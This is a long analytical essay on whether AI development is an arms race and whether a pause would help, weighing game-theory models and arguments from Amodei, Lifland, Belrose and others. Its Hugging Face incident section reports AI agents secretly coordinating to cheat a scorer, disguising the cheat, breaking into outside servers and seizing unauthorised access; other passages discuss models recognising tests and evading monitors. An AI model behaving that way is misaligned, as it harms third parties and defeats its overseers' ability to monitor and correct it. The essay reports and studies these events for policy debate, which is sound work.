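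Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, and that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If a lone racer gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0, as the argument requires, a state should hold back once it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will too. In another, less encouraging example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards a Chinese victory as no better than loss of control, so a rational United States would build unless it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back.

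Cooperation in a trust dilemma may require very little trust or a great deal, depending on how much worse than defeat a catastrophe would be. The argument is a good answer to people who favour racing because they expect the winner to dominate the world. It applies much less to ordinary competition over AI, where advantages come gradually and a country that is behind can catch up. The two authors think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military systems are nearly indistinguishable and both will be widely used.

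### Does a bigger catastrophe deter anyone?

The RAND model generalises the 5% threshold. Two countries choose between a cautious and a faster route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace people at most mental work. Let *A* be the value of getting there first and *B* the value of coming second. Let *x*, which is below one half, be a cautious country's chance of beating a rushing one, and *c* the cost to both countries if either rushes. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

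(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game when the inequality is reversed. The left side is what a country expects to gain by rushing while its rival is careful. On this account greater danger helps, because once *c* is large enough an agreement can hold.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that danger deters no one once a race is under way. He models two players who each assume the other will accelerate, and whoever comes second gets almost nothing. A catastrophe would hurt both players equally whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a player decides whether to wait. Making the catastrophe worse only widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy AGI despite an expected loss. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not stop a race of this kind.

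The worked example shows what this result depends on. Call the cost of catastrophe *D*. Against a rival that is already racing, racing is worth 0.5(1 − *q*) − *qD* and holding back is worth −*pD*. The difference is

0.5(1 − *q*) − (*q* − *p*)*D*

If disaster is as likely with one racer (*p*) as with two (*q*), the harm it would cause (*D*) drops out of the comparison, as Tan finds, and joining the race is always better. If a second racer makes disaster more likely, *D* affects the choice. At *p* = 10% and *D* = 9, holding back becomes the better response to a rival who races once *q* passes about 15%.

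A second racer may add danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader is more careful when the runner-up is further behind. And if the losing side's AI could also escape control, two projects would be more dangerous than one. But the first superintelligence might prevent any other from being built, in which case only the safety of the winner's AI would matter. Tan's result is also little help in judging whether two sides could agree to stop together, since it concerns a player who already expects the other to continue.

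Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, combine several of these factors in a model. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. In one case, two equally capable states compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, with little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. Racing is then the only stable outcome if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state's best choice depends on whether it trusts the other to pause, and above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Greater uncertainty lowers the two limits to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one state is well ahead, it may also pause out of caution while the laggard races to overtake it.

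These figures are probably too favourable to restraint, because a state that "pauses" in this model keeps going with full precautions and can still win. When uncertainty is low, it has about an 18% chance of beating an equal rival that races. A state that really stopped would have no such chance. Two of the authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Still, the results point in the same direction as the RAND model's. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, also finds that adding cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

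### Is it an arms race at all?

Some critics reject the comparison with an arms race altogether. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about risk, argued in the TIME essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) that one side could in principle get ahead and win a normal arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person worries that someone else may sprint and that the ice might break, and concludes that it is better to sprint first and more carefully. Grace argues that an individual's best choice in this situation may be to walk slowly.

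Paul Scharre's objection was about the facts of military spending and adoption, Grace's is about incentives, and a third is about the effects of the phrase itself. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the dangers of race rhetoric and of a real race, including pressure to cut corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. The British policy institute Chatham House (2023) also listed the idea of a race among the entrenched assumptions in AI policy that deserve questioning.

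The rhetoric has grown stronger since. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI, and in September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite both examples in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence and fear that American policy could provoke it to start. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) had already made the chance of provoking a rival one of their main objections to racing.

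Governments act on what they believe, so calling AI development an "arms race" can affect their decisions even if the description is poor. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rhetoric changes little because each side races whatever it expects the other to do. In a stag hunt, expectations decide the result. In the worked example, at 10% danger, a speech that lowers a rival's confidence in the speaker's restraint from 60% to 40% leads the rival to race instead of holding back, even if the speaker had no intention of racing. A false description can therefore become true, which is a good reason to use it carefully. But dropping the phrase would not reassure a government that has other evidence of a rival's ambitions.

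### The facts that decide the game

Whether competition forces governments to race depends most on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with defeat. But both sides have to see the danger, because one confident government can start a race that the other dreads. Suppose one government puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other at 10%, and neither thinks the risk is higher when both race than when only one does. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would have kept an agreement not to race, but once the first is racing, its best option is to race too.

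People also disagree about how much better winning is than losing. If the losing side could soon copy the winner's system or buy access to it, losing might be worth 0.4 instead of 0. Mutual restraint, halfway between winning and losing, would then be worth 0.7, and the 5% threshold would fall to 3%. People who expect a permanent lead and people who expect rivals to catch up within months may therefore be describing games with different payoffs, even if they agree about the danger.

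The result also depends on whose losses count. A company's owners cannot lose more than their company and their own lives, while a catastrophe would fall on everyone. Grace points out that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors may care a great deal. If a company scored the catastrophe at −1 instead of −9, it would be willing to break mutual restraint whenever the danger was below 25%. The American companies could then be in a prisoner's dilemma with one another while their government was in a stag hunt with China. Tan's proposed remedies address this gap between a company's losses and everyone's. Liability would make a developer pay for more of the harm it risks, and sharing the prize would reduce what it gains by coming first.

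## What is the case for a pause, and what would the time be used for?

Racing is a bad bet if it is likely enough to end in catastrophe, so the case for a pause depends on how dangerous AI development is. Supporters argue that the danger is growing and that nobody can measure it well enough to know when to stop. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than developers' ability to align and test the systems.
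2. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before a failure becomes irreversible.
3. The use of AI to improve AI shortens the time between the first warning signs and that point.
4. Developers should therefore stop building more capable systems until they can show that those systems would be safe.

METR's time horizons are growing about tenfold a year. Alignment has no comparable measure, and some of the tests for dangerous capabilities are becoming less useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of the risks from its own models, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

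Nobody knows at what level of capability a failure becomes irreversible, because nobody has seen such a failure. So far developers have been able to shut down agents that escaped, but a more capable system might copy itself to computers that its developer couldn't find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

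Rapid growth makes this ignorance more dangerous. Suppose the threshold lies between 10 and 1,000 times today's time horizon. If the time horizon grows tenfold a year, AI would reach the threshold in one to three years. If automated research doubled the rate of growth, it would take 6 to 18 months. It is also hard to tell whether a model has crossed an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

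The conclusion would place the burden of proof on developers, as drug regulators place it on manufacturers. But it follows from the first three steps only if researchers could use the time to make AI safer, and if the pause would hold, which many critics doubt.

### The letters of 2023 and 2025

In an open letter published on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Early signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

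The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Developers would make existing systems more reliable and easier to interpret. Governments would set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for more safety research.

No major laboratory paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but that it was doing other work on top of GPT-4. Musk launched xAI in July. Governments responded more than the laboratories did. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies that summer, and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November. The letter may have contributed to both, although politicians were already paying attention to AI because of ChatGPT.

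Even a willing laboratory would have had trouble complying. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute or data it used for GPT-4, so a competitor could not easily tell in advance whether a planned system would be more powerful.

The October 2025 statement, whose signatories include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The pause proposed in 2023 could have ended after six months even if the laboratories had learned nothing, whereas this ban would continue until somebody showed that its conditions had been met, which might never happen.

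The later proposal is also narrower, since companies could keep improving their models as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. That probably makes it easier to support. But if nobody knows at what level AI becomes dangerous, a ban that begins at superintelligence may begin too late.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: nobody should build it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, give their reasons in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

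They start from the fact that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them part by part. Training rewards behaviour, but many internal drives can produce the same behaviour during training and then diverge when the system has more options. They compare this to human evolution, which favoured people who liked sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People later invented calorie-free sweeteners, which satisfy the taste without supplying the energy. They argue that a superintelligence with similarly skewed goals would have reasons to acquire resources and prevent anyone from switching it off, and that people would lose any contest with it.

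Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers usually learn from failures, but AI researchers can experiment only on systems too weak to take over. The first system strong enough to do so is also the first real test of whether the method works, and if it fails, nobody gets a second attempt. They therefore want a worldwide ban, enforced by treaty and lasting decades if necessary, rather than a six-month pause. They suggest using the time partly to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that today's researchers can solve the problem.

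Most of this argument is theory and analogy. Evolution had nobody to check its results, whereas developers can examine a model, find unwanted behaviour and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that developers can correct only what they see, and that a system able to recognise a test can behave well during it. Anthropic's admission about models recognising tests partly supports that answer. Even so, the argument is better evidence for a substantial risk than for the near-certainty in the book's title.

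### Aguirre: build tools instead

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a similar ban but says more about what to build in the meantime. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay Keep The Future Human, he distinguishes autonomy, generality and high capability as three properties of AI. A bidding bot is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaGo was highly capable but only at Go. Aguirre would prohibit systems that fully combine all three properties. He calls the remaining systems "Tool AI" and thinks they could supply almost everything people want from the technology, including faster medical research.

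Tools would need guarantees, which for Aguirre means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers already produce such figures in other safety-critical fields. For AI, he hopes that mathematicians and AI-powered software can formally prove certain properties, such as that a person can always shut the system down. He calls this "very ambitious" and says only that tools are "probably, in principle" manageable.

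Aguirre argues for waiting because a society may not survive rushing to build superintelligence, which it could still build later. He concedes that cures would take longer and that this is a real harm. For a rough sense of scale, about 62 million people die each year. Even if advanced AI could have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay would be worth it in lives alone if it lowered the chance of human extinction (8.2 billion deaths) by more than about 0.76 percentage points. On this measure, the case for delay depends on whether the extra year would reduce the risk by that much.

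A more practical difficulty is that the line between tools and other AI systems has blurred. Aguirre wrote that people were still deeply involved in what most systems did at the time. But coding agents now carry out long tasks without supervision. They are general, capable and autonomous to a considerable degree, so a strict version of his rule could require companies to withdraw products they already sell.

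### The Hugging Face incident

People who argue for urgency most often cite an event that happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models on a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those were impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

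Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how a group of AI agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to trick the automated scorer. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. They wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, so they spent days looking for ways to disguise the cheating. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others.

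About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for its messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. None of this raised the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to defeat.

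OpenAI missed early signs of the intrusion. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what the messages meant. They had the server rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents soon had a new message board, and the company did not detect the wider intrusion until July 19.

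OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Dario Amodei worries about a future group of agents that is just as misaligned but more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offers no calculation for this forecast.

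OpenAI had safeguards that it was not using, which weakens the incident as evidence for a halt. It did not run its monitors on these tests. It later found that the instructions and software controls in its public products could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. On this reading, companies should use the protections they have, which they can do without stopping development. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That claim may overstate how well the monitors work, since the company improved some of them using what it had learned about the agents' actions.

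Some of the evidence here also supports Yudkowsky and Soares. OpenAI saw complex cheating and unauthorised communication increase during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training reinforced the cheating. But the agents' behaviour was more mixed than a single hostile purpose would suggest. Some read the message board and refused to take part, and Greenblatt notes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

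The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues confirms much of the behaviour, but it did not examine how far the breach went or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. The records were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Other companies have had similar, less severe incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One case happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories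 can no longer guarantee that agents stay inside their test environments.

### Low risk, for now

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is less dramatic evidence, but more relevant to the argument for a pause. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training.

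The reviewers called Anthropic's internal report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and included no independent experiments. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it removed nothing.

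If models are safe mainly because they are weak, a low rating in July is little evidence that the following year's models will be safe. The finding undermines the plan to continue until the tests show danger, because METR doubted that the tests would show it. It doesn't require anyone to withdraw existing models.

### What would you do with the extra time?

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is a small example of how a pause can be used. Forlini reports that the company stopped some training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any AI development over safety concerns. It did so partly because of the incident and partly because it had judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own policy required a pause. OpenAI isolated its test environments better and extended its monitoring, which added an average of 20% to the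 computing cost of parts of its training. If monitors raise an alarm, staff must now stop the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Two weeks was long enough to improve security, but changing what models do when nobody stops them takes longer. OpenAI is building training exercises that reward a model for reporting that a task is impossible, and others that teach it to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff tested these and other measures on a smaller scale.

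Some of the work researchers want to do would take years. OpenAI's monitors read a model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem, but researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this text does not always reflect what drives the model's behaviour. Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal computations directly. Better tests would have to find failures that occur once in millions of runs. Aguirre's formal proofs would have to extend from short programs to systems with hundreds of billions of parameters.

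Researchers already do all of this while companies keep developing stronger models. A pause would let companies move staff and chips from building models to studying them, as OpenAI did for a short time. The models would also stop changing. A method that takes two years to develop is of limited use if the system it was meant for is obsolete by then.

Outside the laboratories, legislators could use the time to set up agencies and train inspectors, and governments could use it to negotiate. Amodei adds that the public should have more time to decide how society uses AI.

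### A year or two, or many

Amodei's view of a pause has changed since 2023. He thinks a pause "made little sense" then, because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He writes that today's models offer almost endless insight into what can go wrong. He argues that companies could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even one or two more years before models reached critical capabilities and they used that time to work on alignment.

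He is probably right that researchers learn more from today's models, since nobody in 2023 could have observed hundreds of agents organising a break-in. But the comparison with bacteria applies to only part of what the letter's signatories wanted. They also wanted regulators, audits and a register of large computing clusters, which governments could have created during a pause without better models.

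The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks a year or two is far too short. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a December 1 reply to Amodei's second essay on pacing, argues that it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, even with AI helping the safety researchers. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement.

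Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how safe is safe enough. Amodei writes about greatly reducing the risk, while Lifland writes about having high confidence that a superintelligence would be aligned. If two years of work lowered the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, Amodei's claim would be correct, but Lifland would still oppose going ahead.

They may also disagree about how much AI can speed up the work. If alignment would take human researchers ten years, they could finish in two only if AI made them five times as productive. AI may speed up coding and experiments that much, but it is harder to rely on AI to judge whether an AI system is trustworthy, as the METR investigators found when they needed agents to read the records of other agents.

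Neither side has strong evidence for its number of years, because nobody knows how to forecast when a problem that researchers don't yet fully understand will be solved. There is better evidence on how much time particular measures would gain. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help improve later ones. Using his group's forecasting model, Lifland estimates that a waiting period that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and a regulator could lengthen the waiting period, but these delays are well short of the year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference.

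The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that only stopping is enough. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 does not help a driver who can't see the edge. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he revises Amodei's speed in this comparison to 85, because Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days on its own. He calculates that if six more generations of models remained before people lost control, waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days.

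Häggström makes clear that the six generations are an assumption, and the comparison works only if the fog stays as thick as it is, meaning that researchers remain just as unsure how close the danger is. Amodei expects research to reduce that uncertainty while AI development continues slowly. If the research needs mainly time, a pause is safer, because AI gets no closer to the danger point while researchers work. If it needs stronger models to study, researchers might never learn much more during a pause. Amodei used that second argument against a pause in 2023, but it is weaker now that, by his own account, current models provide so much to study. His remaining objections to a pause are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits.

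A pause also needs a rule for when development can resume. Lifland would wait for high confidence, the 2025 signatories would wait for scientific consensus, and Aguirre would wait for a justified estimate of the probability of failure. Aguirre's condition is the most precise, but nobody can yet calculate that probability for a frontier model. Until then, when a pause ended would depend on whose judgement governments accepted and how long they were willing to wait.

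## Why do critics call a pause unworkable or harmful?

Most critics of a pause do not ask how it would end. Some say it will not happen, because too many people stand to lose money or power. Others say it would not work, because development would move elsewhere or leap ahead afterwards. Still others think it would do harm even if everybody complied.

The same critic often argues that politicians will refuse a pause, that a pause would not work, and that it would do harm, but these claims need different evidence. The first depends on what politicians want, and could be correct even if refusing were a terrible mistake. The second requires an explanation of what developers would do during a pause. The third requires a comparison with the risks of carrying on, which critics sometimes leave out.

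*AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, is one of the fullest statements of the case against a pause. Belrose treats the claim that a pause is unworkable separately from the claim that it would be harmful. She thinks governments are unlikely to agree on a worldwide pause, and that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny too likely. Most of her essay is about a pause in only some countries, which she considers the realistic result of campaigning for a pause.

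### The money

The simplest reason to expect no pause is that so many people have invested in AI. In July 2026, Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to AI and that a record third of American wealth depended on the same shares. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027, so a decision that hurt the AI companies would probably hurt the whole economy. Even a company that favoured a pause would do best if it alone kept going, signing up customers while its competitors paused.

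A market fall soon gave some idea of how investors would react to restrictions. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than 5% on November 5, two days after the Democrats won the midterm elections. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) blamed the prospect of a Congress hostile to AI. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, put the loss at $3 trillion and cited fears that new Democratic governors would pause the building of data centres.

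In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) think the real cause was overinvestment. Three weeks before the election, the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, fell 17% soon afterwards. On this view, slower construction could rescue the companies from a race none of them can afford. If chips and buildings are scarce, a company gains less by spending more on training and has less reason to fear a competitor will pull ahead.

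They add that existing models are good enough for almost all ordinary business uses. Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, Fable 5, levelled off at about 11% of the revenue from the company's tools. But they also report that businesses are moving to cheaper open-weight models. That makes a pause riskier for any single company, because if it stopped improving its model, it could soon be competing with open-weight models that are nearly as good and almost free.

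The crash is therefore weak evidence about how investors would treat a pause. It does show that money does not always decide political outcomes. That November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, despite the large sums investors had at stake. Those votes were about local construction, however, and someone who opposes a nearby data centre may have no opinion on frontier training.

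A rule could also slow AI development while letting companies keep earning. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then shift computing power away from capabilities research. In their example, that research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of AI-driven improvements, by a year. The proposal would slow development rather than halt it, and investors who are paying for future models would still object. But it weakens the claim that slowing down means giving up revenue, because more computing power would go to serving the customers who provide that revenue.

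### A jump at the restart

Chips would keep improving during a pause even if models did not. Belrose points out that most proposals leave chip research alone, because the same kinds of processor go into consumer electronics and scientific computers. Between 2006 and 2021, the performance per dollar of graphics processors doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause, and developers could use the whole improvement as soon as the pause ended. Critics call this build-up a hardware overhang. Belrose thinks the resulting jump would be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would have little time to find and fix faults in one system before a far stronger one arrived.

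The size of the jump would depend on how long the pause lasted and what it covered. At Belrose's rate, hardware improves by only 15% in six months but by 74% in two years. Better methods would add to that. If small-scale research continued and doubled training efficiency each year, after two years developers would have 1.74 × 4, or about 7 times, as much effective compute for the same money. If they also kept buying chips and tripled their total computing power each year, the largest possible run would have 9 × 4, or 36 times, as much effective compute. These growth rates are only illustrative, but they show that a pause on training without a limit on chip purchases would produce by far the largest overhang.

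Even the 36-fold jump would take developers no further than they could have gone by the same date without a pause, but they would have skipped the models in between. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a review of the 2023 debate to which Belrose contributed, describes the worry that a pause would replace gradual progress, which lets people debug relatively simple systems, with sudden progress.

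One remedy is to lift the pause in steps. A government that can cap training runs at today's size can also enforce a cap three times as high the following year. Belrose doubts that politicians would manage this. She expects the end of a pause to become a culture war, while progress in countries outside the pause limits the time to resolve it. That is plausible, but it is a reason to write the terms for lifting the pause into the law from the start.

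Belrose also compared the jump with the gradual progress she expected if nobody intervened. She thought returns to computing power would diminish and that well-tested systems from one generation would help align the next. But AI now does part of the research, and METR's time horizons double in less than four months, so there may be a jump even without a pause.

Other critics fear that development would never restart. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that investment depends on momentum that would be hard to recover, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long collapse in funding. The post treats a future without superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Few people share that judgement, but the point about funding is reasonable. AI research recovered from collapses in the 1970s and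 the late 1980s, and each recovery took years.

An AI winter and a large hardware overhang are unlikely to happen together, though, so critics can't count both dangers in full. If investors leave, companies buy fewer chips and chip designers have less money to spend on better ones, which shrinks the overhang. The overhang would stay large only if investors kept paying for chips throughout the pause, and then there would be no winter.

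### Would safety research stall?

Belrose's other main argument is that alignment research depends on a feedback loop, in which researchers observe a fault, try a correction and see whether it works. A pause would leave them testing ideas on old models. She treats the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as a natural experiment. Researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, most of which she thinks did very little to help align powerful AI. She expected another such period if they could use nothing stronger than GPT-4, which she thought was already aligned "pretty well".

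The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because today's models give researchers much more to study, as Amodei acknowledges. Events have also weakened Belrose's case for optimism about training. She argued that training can adjust every part of a model and would almost surely make a secret hostile plan less likely, because such a plan doesn't improve the model's score. That reasoning fails when bad behaviour does improve the score, as cheating did in OpenAI's training before the Hugging Face incident.

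Her argument still matters for how a pause is designed, because a ban that kept researchers away from strong models would prevent the work it was meant to make time for. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers this one of the hardest parts of an international agreement (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). Forbidding all progress is easier than allowing alignment research and approving the next step once it is safe. He thinks it would be difficult for several countries to evaluate a system together without sharing the algorithms behind it.

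### Who would carry on, and who would be in charge?

A partial pause would bind only some developers. Astral Codex Ten notes that the companies most worried about safety are the most likely to obey, so they would lose ground to the others. Belrose adds that researchers who care least about safety could work remotely for laboratories abroad, and that governments outside the pause would compete to attract them. Secret laboratories could rent computing power in those countries. Other companies might exploit the wording of the rules, for example by building a model that stays below the legal limit on parameters but uses them more efficiently.

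Such laboratories would still need advanced chips, which come from very few suppliers, so displacement would be harder than Belrose suggests. Carlsmith agrees that the supply chain gives governments leverage, but warns that better algorithms gradually reduce it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a group with a tenth of the computing power used at the frontier could match the models frozen by a pause in about two years. How much time that leaves depends on who stays out of the pause, whether China would use it to catch up, and how quickly inspectors could find a secret project.

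Belrose also fears that closing the gaps would require an authority strong enough to stop AI development everywhere. Such an authority would have extraordinary power, and nobody could be sure of removing it. Carlsmith supports restraint in principle but shares much of this concern. He worries most that international restraint would concentrate power over AI in too few hands or let authoritarian states gain ground.

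This is the most serious form of the claim that a pause would do harm, because the harm grows as enforcement improves. It applies less to weaker arrangements. Carlsmith mentions treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention and inspection bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, neither of which has become a world government. The race can also concentrate power, as Katzke and Futerman argued about a project to build superintelligence. A critic who rejects a pause for fear of tyranny has to explain why the winner of a race would be less dangerous than a body of inspectors.

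### What delay costs

Amodei now wants companies to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

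These are all reasons a pause would be undesirable. None shows that it is infeasible, and the promise to stop implies that at least one company could. Lifland also disagrees with him about desirability. Lifland wants an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Under that plan, the worry about authoritarian states could justify ending a pause but doesn't rule out trying one.

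Neither side usually estimates the benefits of AI carefully enough. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, moved into AI because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up medicine. If a cure depends on better frontier models, a year's pause delays it by a year, and people die in the meantime. But a drug that AI designs quickly still has to go through years of clinical trials. During a pause on new models, researchers could still use existing ones, and regulators could still make trials faster.

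Katja Grace's 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* answers many of these objections. One of its examples is the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace cites the ban as evidence that societies do hold back valuable technologies, but it is equally good evidence for critics who say that such restrictions can last for decades and lead to deaths.

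The economic cost so far looks smaller. MacCarthy and Klaus cite a Bank of England report that AI has added about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024. Losing all of that for two years would leave an economy 0.2% to 0.4% smaller, though a pause would not remove the models that produced the gain. But Amodei's argument is about what much stronger models might do, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

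People who want AI's benefits quickly may have reason to slow down, because one serious accident could lead governments to impose a longer and cruder ban than any the companies are now discussing. Rao (2026) sums up this argument as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

### "They could just stop"

When more than a thousand AI employees signed the letter of July 2026, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied: "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web reported a related suspicion that large companies ask for safety rules to keep smaller competitors out. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made that accusation about Amodei's November proposals, calling them "regulatory capture". The term means an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it.

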